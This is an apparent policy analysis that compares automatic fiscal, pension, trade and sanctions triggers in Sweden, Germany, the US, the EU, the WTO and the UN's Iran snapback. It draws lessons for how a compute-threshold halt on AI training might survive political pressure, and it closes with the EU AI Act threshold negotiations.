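It's also hard to tell whether the amendments to Sweden's pension brake weakened it or kept it in working order, because each had a respectable technical reason and also made the next cut gentler. Barr and Diamond (2011), in *Improving Sweden's Automatic Pension Adjustment Mechanism*, criticised the brake because it could cause large shocks for retirees and favour workers over them. The parties agreed on further changes in 2014, and only a third of any imbalance now affects pensions in the first year.

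In 2026 the politicians were arguing over a surplus. The balance ratio for the year was 1.1695. European Pensions' *75-year projections confirm long-term financial stability of Swedish income pension system* reports an official estimate that the buffer funds would have to lose about 89% of their value to trigger the brake. All eight parties in parliament had agreed on a matching "accelerator" that raises pensions when the ratio exceeds 1.15. It pays out a third of the excess, so at a ratio of 1.18 pensions would rise by an extra 1%.

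The accelerator became law on 1 August 2026, six weeks before a general election. The minister responsible, Anna Tenje, called it "both right and fair", according to European Pensions' *Swedish government submits surplus sharing bill to parliament*. But the parties showed some restraint. An official inquiry in 2004 had proposed paying out above 1.10, and in its bill, *Utdelning av överskott i inkomstpensionssystemet* (Regeringen, 2026), the government expected no payout in 2027 or 2028. Sharing a surplus is easy to agree on, so the eight-party consensus is weak evidence of what would happen if the brake came on again.

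### Germany's formula, kept in principle

German parties had fought over automatic pension cuts for a decade before the 2008 suspension. In 1997, Helmut Kohl's centre-right government passed a "demographic factor" that would lower pensions as people lived longer. The Social Democrats refused to cooperate, campaigned against it and abolished it after they won the 1998 election.

They then needed something very like the demographic factor. In 2001 they introduced the Riester factor, which was meant to hold annual pension increases about half a percentage point lower for several years. In 2004 they added a "sustainability factor", which slows increases when the number of pensioners grows faster than the number of contributors. Weaver thinks bringing back the demographic factor under its old name would have been political suicide. They also capped the sustainability factor's effect to satisfy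 trade unions and the party's left wing.

By 2008, the Social Democrats were governing with Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats, and an election was due the next year. Pensions had hardly risen for several years while prices and sales tax had gone up. The coalition suspended the Riester factor for 2008 and 2009, at an estimated cost of €2.6 billion, and planned to apply the two skipped deductions in 2012 and 2013. The Left Party voted against the law because it wanted a 4% increase. The Free Democrats and the Greens voted against it because younger workers would have to pay.

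The comparison with Sweden suggests that keeping losses small is not enough to protect a rule. Germany switched off part of its pension formula even though its pensioners faced only a slower increase, while Swedish pensioners faced an actual cut. Weaver attributes the difference largely to party competition. Germany's Social Democrats had a rival on their left that could offer pensioners more, and the large parties had no standing agreement like the Swedish one to keep them together.

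The next intervention was much bigger. Since 2018, the pension level has had a floor of 48%. This level is a standard pension, after 45 years of average earnings, as a percentage of average earnings. The floor was due to lapse in 2025. In its bill to extend it, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stabilisierung des Rentenniveaus* (Bundesregierung, 2025), the government explained that the normal formula would otherwise apply again from 2026 and clearly lower the pension level. The Bundestag passed the extension on 5 December 2025, despite opposition from younger Christian Democrats, and the floor now runs to 2031.

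The sustainability factor has therefore stayed in the law, but legislators have largely kept it from lowering the pension level. In a statement to parliament, the economist Martin Werding noted that the coalition promised to keep the factor in principle, and he objected to suspending the core of earlier reforms. The German trade union federation, DGB, wanted the floor to last longer. It calculated that the pension level in 2031 would be about one percentage point higher than under the old law. The formula would start lowering the level again in 2032, but from that higher base, so the extra point would be permanent and taxpayers would cover the cost.

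Germany was nevertheless writing another automatic rule in late 2026. The labour ministry's reform, set out in *Stabilität und Gerechtigkeit in der Rente auch in Zukunft* (BMAS, 2026), would tie the retirement age to life expectancy and guarantee new pensioners at least today's pension level while a funded scheme is being established. The cabinet was due to approve the plans in December. A news report, *Rentenentwurf verfehlt Einsparziele der Kommission* (2026), said the draft fell well short of the recommendations of the government's own commission for stabilising contributions. Politicians evidently still find formulas attractive after overriding them, as we'd expect if part of their appeal is that they put off the loss.

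### Who may pull the trigger?

The United States tried an automatic rule on the federal budget with the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985, which Senator Warren Rudman, one of its sponsors, called a bad idea whose time had come. The act set a maximum deficit for each year, starting at $171.9 billion for 1986 and falling to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was too far above the target, the president had to order across-the-board cuts, half from defence and half from domestic programmes. Social Security and several programmes for poor people were exempt.

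Congress didn't trust the president to do the forecasting alone, so its budget office and the president's each produced an estimate. The Comptroller General, who runs Congress's auditing agency, reviewed both and set the size of the cuts. The president then had to order those cuts unchanged.

Mike Synar, a congressman who had opposed the Act, challenged this arrangement in court, as did a union of federal employees whose retired members had lost an inflation increase. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled for them by seven votes to two. It held that the Comptroller General could not carry out the law, which is the executive's job, because Congress had the power to remove him. The majority rejected the argument by the Act's defenders that he was only doing arithmetic, since he had to interpret the Act and exercise judgment about the facts behind the estimates.

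The drafters had foreseen this and included a fallback under which Congress itself would vote on the cuts, but needing a vote meant the trigger was no longer automatic. In 1987, Congress gave the job to the president's budget office and postponed the zero-deficit target to 1993.

An American AI trigger would run into the same problem. Somebody has to decide whether two linked training runs count as one, and which operations belong in the total. After *Bowsher*, Congress can't give that job to an officer it can remove. If Congress gives the job to an executive agency instead, a president who opposes a halt will supervise the people doing the count.

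The first automatic cuts under the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, worth $11.7 billion, took effect in March 1986. Most larger ones did not last. The Act applied to the forecast deficit and had no penalty for missing the target afterwards, so an optimistic forecast could meet the target as well as real savings could. Congress also moved payments between years, including a military payday. The 1990 deficit was $221 billion, against an original target of $36 billion and a revised target of $100 billion. By that autumn, the formula required cuts that neither party would accept, and Congress and President George H. W. Bush replaced the deficit targets with limits on spending.

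### A threat that was supposed to stay a threat

The Budget Control Act of 2011 came out of a standoff over the federal debt limit. It set up a committee of twelve members of Congress, six from each party, to find at least $1.2 trillion of savings over ten years. If it failed, automatic cuts would follow, again divided between defence and domestic programmes. Few people in either party wanted these cuts, which were meant to frighten the committee into a deal. The defence half was aimed mainly at Republicans and the domestic half at Democrats.

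The committee failed anyway, in November 2011. Congress delayed the cuts by two months, but they began on 1 March 2013, at about $85 billion for that year, and the rule held for a while.

The first exceptions went to the people who could complain the loudest. In April 2013, air traffic controllers started taking unpaid days off, which delayed flights. Within a week, Congress let the aviation agency shift money to end the delays. Congress made no similar exception that spring for children who lost places in Head Start, a preschool programme for poor families. It then raised the spending limits for two years at a time in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019. War funding didn't count towards the limits, so some ordinary defence spending was moved into it.

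The cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, has lasted much better. Medicare still pays doctors and hospitals 2% less than it otherwise would. Congress suspended the cut during the pandemic but has also extended it into the 2030s, partly to offset the cost of other laws. The cut doesn't disrupt airports, and patients don't see it on their bills.

A halt trigger meant as a threat could fail in the same way. Legislators might accept a harsh formula because they expect companies to agree on safety standards before the trigger fires. If the companies don't agree, legislators will be left with a rule they never intended to use.

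### Seventeen reprieves for doctors

Politicians kept cancelling the cuts required by another Medicare rule but left its formula in place. The Sustainable Growth Rate, which Congress adopted in 1997, set a target for spending on doctors' services that was tied to the growth of the economy. If spending went over the target, the formula reduced the fee for each service the following year.

The formula first cut fees in 2002, by about 5%. Doctors warned that they would stop taking Medicare patients, and Congress blocked the next cut. It then passed seventeen temporary fixes, some lasting a year and others a month or two, before repealing the formula in April 2015. The vote was 392 to 37 in the House and 92 to 8 in the Senate.

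The cancelled cuts accumulated because the formula carried overspending forward from year to year. Suppose spending is 3% over the target and Congress cancels the 3% cut. If spending then overshoots by another 3%, the formula requires a cut of about 6%, plus something extra to recover the earlier excess. Each cancellation therefore made the next cut larger and harder for Congress to allow, and by 2015 the scheduled cut had reached about 21%.

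Each AI override would probably make the next halt harder to enforce, too. If a government lets one company train at three times the threshold, its rivals will want the same, and companies will build bigger data centres on the assumption that the next halt won't happen either. Enforcing the original threshold would then mean idling far more equipment than the first halt would have.

The doctors' formula also lasted so long partly because official budget forecasters have to assume that current law will take effect, so they counted savings from cuts that hardly anyone expected. Repeal would have raised the projected deficit by well over $100 billion. A government could similarly keep an AI trigger it no longer enforces because it could still cite the rule in speeches and treaty talks.

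### Why military bases did close

A town loses jobs when a military base closes, so its representatives in Congress fight hard to prevent it. Their opposition kept the Pentagon from closing any major base between 1977 and 1988. Then Congress changed the procedure, and more than 350 installations closed in five rounds between 1988 and 2005.

Officials, rather than a formula, chose these bases. From 1991 on, the Pentagon proposed a list using published criteria, such as military value and cost. An independent commission held hearings, visited bases and changed the list. In 2005, for example, it saved a submarine base in Connecticut and a naval shipyard in Maine. The president could accept or reject the whole list but couldn't pick out individual bases. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress voted to stop all of them.

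Congress never blocked a list of base closures. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against doing so. Most members had no base on the list, and saving a colleague's base would have meant reopening the question of whether to close their own. Members who lost a base could still make speeches, vote against the closures and tell their constituents that they had fought to the end. The procedure let them avoid blame without stopping the closures.

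In this case, people made all the difficult judgments before the automatic part began. This counts against the idea that a numerical rule is the best way to get painful decisions through. It seems to have mattered more that the losses came as a package, that most legislators lost nothing, and that a majority had to act to stop the package.

Even so, the arrangement depended on the president's restraint. In 1995 the commission voted to close large Air Force maintenance depots in California and Texas. Bill Clinton, who faced an election the next year, accepted the list but proposed keeping much of the work there under private contractors. Republicans accused him of cheating, and Congress did not authorise another round until December 2001. That round took place in 2005, and Congress has since refused the Pentagon's repeated requests for another.

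### Where the conflict went

| Rule | Who lost | Did it fire? | What politicians did | Where the conflict went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada Pension Plan trigger | Nobody by 2011; contributors and pensioners would have | No | Dismissed the chief actuary before his first report | The assumptions behind the forecast |
| Swedish pension brake | Pensioners, except the poorest | Yes, in 2010 | Averaged the trigger over three years and cut pensioners' taxes | A standing group of party negotiators |
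| German pension formula | Pensioners | Partly | Suspended one factor, then put a floor under the result | How long the floor lasts and who pays for it |
| Gramm-Rudman-Hollings | Defence and domestic programmes | Yes, but the largest cuts didn't last | Moved the targets, then replaced them | The courts and the forecasts |
| Budget Control Act | Defence and domestic programmes | Yes, in 2013 | Raised the limits four times | Exemptions and two-year budget deals |
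| Medicare fee formula | Doctors | Yes, in 2002 | Cancelled every later cut, then repealed the formula | Repeated deadlines and lobbying |
| Base closures (contrast) | Towns near the bases | No formula; a commission chose | Let every list through | Whether to allow another round |

None of the six formulas removed the conflict. It tended to shift to whichever part of the rule was easiest to change without a public repeal, which was a forecast in Canada, a single factor in Germany and a target date in the American budget.

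These seven cases are a poor sample, because they are well known partly for their drama, while formulas that work without incident get little attention. In *The Politics of Budget Consolidation in Britain and Germany*, Zohlnhöfer describes some less dramatic examples. In the early 1980s, Margaret Thatcher's government began raising most benefits in line with prices alone, rather than with prices or wages, whichever grew faster. This took a good deal of money from claimants over time but caused little controversy, because many voters didn't understand what the change meant. In 1981 the government also left income tax allowances unchanged despite high inflation, and insiders were amazed at how many people failed to see this as a tax increase.

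### What keeps a rule alive

Weaver found that automatic pension rules last longest when the parties that adopted them continue to act like a cartel, with all of them declining to seek votes by attacking the cuts. This requires less than consensus, because the public need only be resigned to the cuts. A cartel is most fragile when a new party can appeal to the people who are losing out. The Sweden Democrats tried this in 2010 with an advertisement that offered voters a choice between a brake on immigration and a brake on pensions. They entered parliament for the first time, but the five parties in the pension group held together. By 2026 the Sweden Democrats had joined the group.

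A rule that one side passes alone is at risk when the government changes, as Kohl's demographic factor was. Institutions that make new laws hard to pass can also protect a formula, because its defenders only have to block changes. But the American cases suggest that this protection is limited. Congress is slow to legislate, yet it passed seventeen reprieves for doctors because almost nobody wanted to use the available vetoes.

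Spreading losses over several years also helps automatic rules hold, according to Weaver, particularly if pensions can grow more slowly instead of falling. Frequent reviews keep each adjustment small, but some will fall in election years. Infrequent reviews coincide with fewer elections but require larger cuts. Weaver's example is Italy, which originally planned to review its pension formula every ten years and risked a huge reaction each time.

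His last point is that experts and politicians differ on how clearly to explain the rule. Experts want people to know how the formula will affect them, so that they can save more or retire later. Politicians prefer to be vague, because a clear warning might stop the reform from passing. In Sweden, the new system's complexity helped it get adopted, and its supporters tried to replace the word "brake" with "automatic balancing mechanism".

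### Why a halt is a hard case

An AI halt fails most of these tests. A pension formula can take 1% from everyone, but a threshold stops an entire training run. The loss is immediate, and the firms that bear it know exactly what they have lost. Making the rule vague wouldn't help, because a halt trigger is supposed to discourage companies from building data centres they won't be allowed to use, and they can only respond to a rule they understand. Companies that understand the rule will also oppose it before it passes.

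A further difficulty is that an AI company can choose when to start a training run, whereas nobody in Sweden could choose when the stock market would fall. If the company expected politicians to be more generous before an election, it could plan to reach the threshold in the final weeks of a campaign.

A cross-party cartel is conceivable in countries where the parties already share worries about AI. It would be much harder in the United States because, as Weaver notes, American parties have weak discipline and their members often act as individual political entrepreneurs. Even a few defectors from each party could offer the companies an exemption. The closest American parallel is probably the doctors' case, in which a well-organised profession could point to sympathetic patients. An AI company might do the same if it could claim that its next model would help develop drugs.

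The base closures, however, give some reason to think an AI halt could hold. Pensioners live in every constituency, while the companies that train frontier models are concentrated in a few places. Most legislators have no such company in their district and could let a halt stand without upsetting constituents, as most members of Congress did with the lists of bases. This advantage would shrink as data centres and AI investments spread across the country.

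Weakening an AI halt would also do more lasting damage than weakening a pension formula. When Germany suspended the Riester factor for two years, it could plan to make the missing deductions later. If a government suspends an AI halt for three months and a company finishes a training run in that time, the company will still have the model after the halt resumes.

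## What happens when governments share an automatic rule?

Germany could suspend part of its pension formula in 2008 because one parliament controlled it. A government that shares a rule with others can't suspend it alone, which is why reformers like to bind themselves through international agreements. But the governments must first agree on the rule's numbers, and later one of them must be willing to tell another that it has broken the rule. The European Union's limit on budget deficits is the shared rule that has been tested the longest.

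### Europe's 3% limit

In the Maastricht Treaty, EU governments agreed to limit their annual budget deficits to 3% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The 3% figure had little basis in theory. Guy Abeille, a former French budget official, has said that he and a colleague came up with it in less than an hour in 1981, when President Mitterrand wanted a simple rule he could use to refuse his ministers' requests for money.

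Germany's finance minister in the 1990s, Theo Waigel, wanted fines to follow automatically when a country exceeded the deficit limit. France and others insisted that ministers should decide. Under the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, the European Commission, the EU's executive, examined the figures and recommended action. Its recommendations took effect only if finance ministers approved them by a qualified majority, in which larger countries' votes counted for more.

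By 2003 Germany itself was over the limit, and so was France. According to European Sources Online, France had until 3 October to act on its deficit, and on 8 October the Commission judged five French measures insufficient and recommended that ministers take the procedure further. The ministers put off the decision until 25 November, after the French finance minister promised to reduce the deficit. Only the Netherlands, Austria and Finland opposed the delay, according to Agence Europe's *Postponement until 25 November of decision on French excessive deficit* (2003). By the time ministers met again, the Commission had found that Germany had missed its deadline too.

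On 25 November the ministers declined to follow the Commission's recommendations and put both procedures on hold. France and Germany could not vote on their own cases, but each could vote on the other's. The European Central Bank warned of "serious dangers" in its *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions*, and the Commission repeated its regret the next day in *President Prodi statement on yesterday's Council conclusions* (2003). The bank had thought the recommendations already stretched the rules to their limit, so the ministers were rejecting a fairly lenient proposal.

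The ministers argued that they had kept the threat of sanctions alive. A leaked American diplomatic cable, available in Scoop's *Ecb On the Stability and Growth Pact*, records an EU official's view that they held the procedure in "abeyance" to keep that leverage. The Commission took them to court. In July 2004 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the decision to put the procedures on hold, but it accepted that ministers did not have to vote for what the Commission recommended. Governments loosened the pact in 2005, and neither France nor Germany paid a fine.

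### The vote that ran backwards

After the debt crisis that began in Greece, the EU made penalties harder to stop. *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) allowed the Commission to recommend that a country using the euro hand over a deposit worth 0.2% of its GDP. According to a summary from the European Parliament, the recommendation would take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it within ten days. The same rule applied to fines. In an economy of €2,000 billion, a little smaller than Italy's, a fine of 0.2% would be €4 billion.

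A country facing a penalty therefore needed a large majority of the other governments to block it, where previously a large minority had been enough. But the reversal applied only to the penalty. Ministers still voted in the ordinary way on whether a country had done enough about its deficit, and the Commission could recommend reducing or cancelling the fine.

Spain and Portugal tested the EU's deficit rules in 2016. Spain's deficit had been about 5% of GDP the year before, and Portugal's more than 4%. On 12 July, ministers found that neither country had taken effective action. Two weeks later the Commission recommended fines of zero, citing the difficult economic circumstances and the reforms both countries had made. Ministers would have needed a qualified majority to insist on real fines, so a voting rule designed to make fines hard to block instead made it hard to overturn the Commission's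 decision to waive them.

The reversed vote changed who let the offender off, and so who got the blame. In 2003, the Commission and the central bank had criticised the finance ministers. In 2016, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, who chaired the euro-area finance ministers, called the Commission's decision disappointing. Some of his colleagues may have been glad not to have to make it. Fining a government for running too large a deficit is awkward in any case, because the fine makes the deficit larger.

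In the euro's first twenty-five years, the EU fined no member state for an excessive deficit, but it fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 and Austria about €27 million in 2018 because regional authorities had misreported their finances. Parties to an AI treaty might likewise find it easier to punish a government for hiding a training run than for allowing one that everybody knew about.

The 3% line still seems to have influenced budgets. International Monetary Fund economists Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender found in *Bunching at 3 Percent* (2018) that deficits clustered around the limit after governments adopted it. Very large deficits became rarer, but so did surpluses. A compute threshold might similarly lead developers to plan training runs that finish just below it.

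### Nineteen requests for an exception

Governments reformed the deficit rules again in 2024. They kept the 3% limit, but each country now negotiates its own path for public spending with the Commission, over four years or up to seven. The reform also lowered the fines, to at most 0.05% of GDP every six months, partly because officials might be willing to impose smaller ones. In the €2,000 billion economy, each fine would be at most €1 billion.

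The exceptions soon became worth much more than the fines. In 2025 the EU introduced a "national escape clause" that let countries spend an extra 1.5% of GDP a year on defence until 2028, which would be €30 billion a year in a €2 trillion economy. Eighteen states had activated it by October 2026, according to *Europe's Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires* (Heimberger, 2026). They include Germany, whose finance minister had once wanted automatic fines.

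In September 2026, Italy became the nineteenth country to apply. Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026) reports that the EU had by then widened the clause to cover some spending on energy security. Countries may use up to 0.3% of GDP a year for this, within the original 1.5%. The Commission supported Italy's request after concluding that it would not endanger the country's finances in the medium term, and ministers then had a month to decide.

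Russia's war in Ukraine gave European governments a serious reason to spend more on defence, and a rule that prevented them from doing so would not have lasted. It's less obvious that energy belongs under the same clause. Each new category gives other ministries an argument for including their own spending. The limits must eventually apply again, and Heimberger expects social spending, about 40% of government expenditure in the EU, to come under the most pressure when the clause lapses.

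In November 2026 the EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, called compliance with the fiscal rules "imperative" for their credibility, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of fiscal peril as defence spending climbs* (2026). RBC's *Еврокомиссар заявил о «критическом рубеже» для финансов ЕС* (2026) reports that the Commission forecast EU deficits would rise to 3.8% of GDP by 2028. Governments have left the 3% figure unchanged and argued instead about whether a country has done enough to comply and which spending should count.

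### How large is an import surge?

In the Doha Round of trade talks, governments fought over the trigger number. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) began these talks in 2001 to lower trade barriers. Each member has a maximum tariff, or "bound rate", for each product, and the previous round had set most of these ceilings. Many developing countries were afraid to lower theirs because a surge of cheap food imports could ruin their farmers.

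Ministers meeting in Hong Kong in 2005 promised these countries a special safeguard mechanism, which would let them raise tariffs temporarily if imports surged or prices collapsed, without having to prove that the imports had harmed anyone. The ministers left the "precise arrangements to be further defined". VoxEU's *The botched Doha Round negotiations on a Special Safeguard Mechanism* traces the later failure to this decision, which gave governments a right to the safeguard before they had agreed when they could use it.

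By July 2008, members had accepted the safeguard in principle. SupplyChainBrain's *WTO director general calls for continued efforts in wake of collapse* explains that they still disagreed about import surges in which the extra duty would push a tariff above the previous round's ceiling. Kanth (2008) reported the competing figures from Geneva in *Safeguards deal rift jeopardises Doha trade talks*. In the table, 100% means the normal level of imports over a base period.

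| Who | Imports needed before a tariff could pass the old ceiling |
|---|---|
| India | 115% |
| Pascal Lamy, head of the WTO | 140% |
| United States | 140% or more |

India also wanted large extra duties, 25% to 30% above the ceiling, on products whose tariffs it was not cutting. About 100 developing countries backed its position, according to *WTO talks near collapse as delegates ponder what comes next* (Khor, 2008). The United States also had allies in the developing world. Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, lists Argentina, Uruguay and Thailand among the opponents in earlier talks. These countries exported food and did not want to lose access to their customers' markets.

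Suppose a country normally imports 100,000 tonnes of rice a year. If imports rise to 130,000 tonnes, the Indian trigger fires, but the American one, set at 140% of normal imports, doesn't. India argued that farmers living close to subsistence could be ruined well before imports had risen by 40%. The South Centre's *Analysis of Lamy's Special Safeguard Mechanism Numbers* (2008) listed the 140% trigger among several constraints that put developing countries at a disadvantage.

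Exporters worried that a low trigger would stop ordinary trade. The draft compared each year's imports with the average of the previous three years, and that average lags behind when trade is growing. If imports grow by a steady 8% a year, they are always about 16% above the three-year average:

1.08³ ÷ [(1 + 1.08 + 1.08²) ÷ 3] ≈ 1.16

The 115% trigger would therefore fire every year even without a surge. Imports would have to grow by about 19% a year to reach 140%. Both sides had a reasonable case, since the low trigger would catch much normal growth and the high one would miss many of the surges that hurt farmers.

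The American position was a little harder to defend given what rich countries already had. Since 1995, 39 WTO members, including the United States and the EU but not India, had been able to use an older safeguard on certain farm products. Its basic triggers lie between 105% and 125%, though its extra duties are smaller than those India wanted.

### Was the number really the problem?

The July meeting "collapsed unceremoniously after nine days" (South Centre, 2008). Most accounts blamed a clash between Kamal Nath, India's commerce minister, and Susan Schwab, the US trade representative, who accused each other of inflexibility. India's general election was less than a year away, and Nath could present himself at home as the defender of poor farmers. Schwab could say that she had refused a deal that might raise tariffs.

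*The special safeguard fiasco in the WTO* (2009) disputes this story of a simple conflict of interest. Before that July, ministers had never discussed the safeguard's principles or its likely effect on trade, so they were bargaining over a percentage without having agreed on its purpose. They also had not settled the dispute over cotton, in which other countries wanted the United States to cut its subsidies. Some negotiators suspected that Washington preferred the talks to fail over the safeguard rather than over cotton.

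The safeguard's automatic design probably made agreement harder. Under ordinary WTO safeguards, a government has to investigate whether imports have seriously injured its producers, so exporters can contest each case later. The new mechanism would have involved no such investigation, so exporters had to negotiate all their protection into the trigger and the limits on the duty. In 2015 ministers in Nairobi again agreed that developing countries would have a right to the safeguard, but left the details to further talks.

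### How the Iran snapback worked

Diplomats designed the "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran to get around a veto. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. If Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions, as any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can.

The drafters therefore reversed the question. The full text of resolution 2231 is in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), and the procedure has three steps:

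1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of something it believes to be "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If that resolution fails, whether through a veto or a lack of votes, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again at the end of the thirtieth day.

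So a veto in the second step brings the sanctions back. The participant that complained can still stop the process by telling the Council that the parties have resolved the issue.

Only the consequence of the snapback was automatic. The nuclear deal set numerical limits, including one of 300 kg on Iran's stock of enriched uranium, but no measurement could start the snapback. A government had to decide to complain, and everybody would know which government it was.

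The United States tried this in August 2020, two years after President Trump had left the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected the attempt because they thought a country that had withdrawn could no longer complain. Washington answered, correctly, that the resolution named it as a participant. The Council's presidents declined to act, the UN did not restore the sanctions, and other governments carried on as before.

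### Snapback without consensus

France, Germany and Britain began the same process on 28 August 2025. Their statement, which the German Federal Foreign Office published, called Iran's non-compliance "clear and deliberate". They had little time left, because the snapback was due to expire on 18 October. An expert interviewed by Just Security thought the Security Council was unlikely to impose new sanctions after that date unless Iran clearly moved towards a weapon.

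The three governments used the 30 days to bargain. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with nuclear inspectors, dealt with concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations, but its response did not satisfy them. On 19 September only four Council members voted to continue the relief, with nine against and two abstaining. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records the debate. A week later the Council rejected a six-month extension by the same margin, and on 27 September the UN's staff treated the sanctions as back in force.

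The reversed vote changed the legal outcome. The resolution to continue sanctions relief fell five votes short, so the sanctions returned without anyone having to veto it. If the Council had needed a new resolution to impose them, Russia and China would almost certainly have blocked it.

Russia and China said that no valid snapback had occurred, mainly because a required step was missing. According to Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026), a complaint under the nuclear deal first goes through a joint commission, foreign ministers and possibly an advisory board. These stages can take about fifty days. The Europeans had complained under this procedure in January 2020, but Russia maintained in a statement circulated by the United Nations (2025) that the commission had never met to consider the complaint. China added that the commission could not work properly after the American withdrawal,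 according to the PIR Center's *JCPOA at a Deadlock* (2025).

They also argued that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves by keeping some of their sanctions on Iran. Russia's version, in Iran Watch's *Foreign Ministry Statement on Expiration of UN Security Council Resolution 2231*, is that a party that systematically violates an agreement can't use its mechanisms.

The Europeans replied in a letter, published by the UK government (2025), that they had tried for years to resolve the dispute. Britain's representative told the Council that the resolution required only a notification from a participant. She had the better case on the wording of the resolution, which only "encourages" participants to use the deal's own procedures first. But the deal itself puts those procedures before a complaint to the Council, so the objection had some basis.

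Iran International's *Russia says Iran erred by agreeing to nuclear deal sanctions 'trap'* (2025) reports that Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, later called the snapback wording a "legal trap" that Iran had surprised Moscow by accepting. His complaint weakens the claim that the snapback had not worked, because he would have had little reason to complain if it had failed.

Western governments blamed Iran for the return of the sanctions. China and Russia blamed the United States for leaving the deal, and Iran's foreign minister accused the three European governments of having "buried" diplomacy. The procedure did very little to shield the Europeans from blame, because they had chosen to start it. It may have done more for South Korea, which held the Council's presidency that month, abstained, and pointed out that the vote followed from the terms of the resolution.

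### Sanctions with nobody to watch them

Russia's representative told the Council in September 2025, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). Russia and China have since acted on that position. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* shows that the permanent members were still arguing at a June 2026 meeting about whether the sanctions existed. Russia and China had tried to block the meeting but lost the vote eleven to two.

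Russia and China had more success against the bodies meant to monitor compliance. The snapback restored a sanctions committee and a panel of independent experts. A year later, the committee had no chair and was largely paralysed, according to Massoud (2026) in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*. The panel never had any members because Council members had to approve them by consensus, according to Nichols (2026) in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*.

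The committee has no fixed term, but the panel's mandate needed renewing, and Russia and China vetoed the renewal on 17 September 2026. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) quotes an American diplomat who said that the experts "would have shined the light" on prohibited cooperation with Iran. France was considering a monitoring team outside the UN. The drafters in 2015 had protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but not the monitoring.

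### What rivals could borrow for a halt

The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran is the best model for a halt agreement between rival powers, because it made the restriction the default. The MIRI draft treaty's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP has the same advantage. But Iran had no seat on the Security Council, whereas the United States and China would both judge an AI halt and be the countries most likely to break it.

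France and Germany in 2003 are a closer parallel. Each had a deficit to excuse and could vote on the other's case. If an American company and a Chinese one both crossed the threshold, the two governments might find it convenient to accept each other's explanations. Other members of the treaty could complain, as the Dutch, Austrians and Finns did, but they would have even less influence than those three had.

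A government might also welcome a halt that affected only its rival. In the Doha talks, countries that expected to use the safeguard wanted a low trigger, while those that expected to suffer from it wanted a high one. Suppose an American company plans a run of 10²⁷ FLOP and the best Chinese company can manage only 10²⁶. A threshold of 3 × 10²⁶ would stop the American run and leave the Chinese one alone, so negotiators on both sides would know which country each proposed threshold would help. It would help if they first agreed on what danger the threshold is meant to prevent, which the trade ministers failed to do.

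The Iran dispute suggests more specific precautions. Negotiators could state whether a complaint must pass through every earlier stage, and let the process continue if the accused government refuses to attend. They could also appoint inspectors before any breach occurs, for long terms that continue unless both powers agree to end them. If the Iran panel had existed in September 2025 with terms like these, Russia and China couldn't have emptied it by withholding their approval.

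These rules give little guidance on how to stop an industry outright. The EU threatened fines, and the WTO safeguard would have raised tariffs. The restored UN resolutions order Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which on paper halts an industry. But Iran ignored that order for years when it first applied, and the sanctions could only inflict economic harm for its refusal. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites instead. Neither the United States nor China could do that to the other's data centres without risking a much larger war.

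The snapback gave diplomats 30 days to settle the dispute before sanctions returned, but an AI treaty would have to stop a training run before governments argued over it. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 10,000 H100s reaches the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours and would perform about 26 times that many in 30 days. If one government could start the process just by stating its belief that the other had broken the treaty, as was possible with Iran, each power could shut down the other's training for a month whenever it liked.

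## How were the compute thresholds in EU and US rules fought over?

The European Union and several American governments have put compute thresholds into their AI rules, at 10²⁵ FLOP in Europe and 10²⁶ in the United States. A developer that crosses one must do things like notify officials, assess its model's risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to stop training. Even so, these thresholds are the closest evidence of how companies and governments would treat the number in a halt trigger. They fought over the number itself in Europe and mostly over the duties attached to it in America.

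### A number that ended an argument

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI by its use, so software for screening job applicants would face stricter rules than a spam filter. EU governments and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

By autumn 2023, most of the Parliament wanted strict rules for all of these models. Spain, which chaired the governments' side of the talks, suggested a graduated scheme with tougher duties for the most powerful ones. TIME reported that Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, two of Europe's most prominent AI companies, had argued against regulating the models at all.

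France and Germany, where the two companies are based, then asked for the whole approach to be withdrawn, arguing that it would hurt firms like Mistral. The Parliament's negotiators reportedly walked out of the meeting early. An adviser to one member of the Parliament said afterwards that he would have given the law a 10% chance at most, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. On 18 November, Italy joined France and Germany in a paper that called for a code of conduct instead of rules in the law, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports. Another meeting nine days later made no progress.

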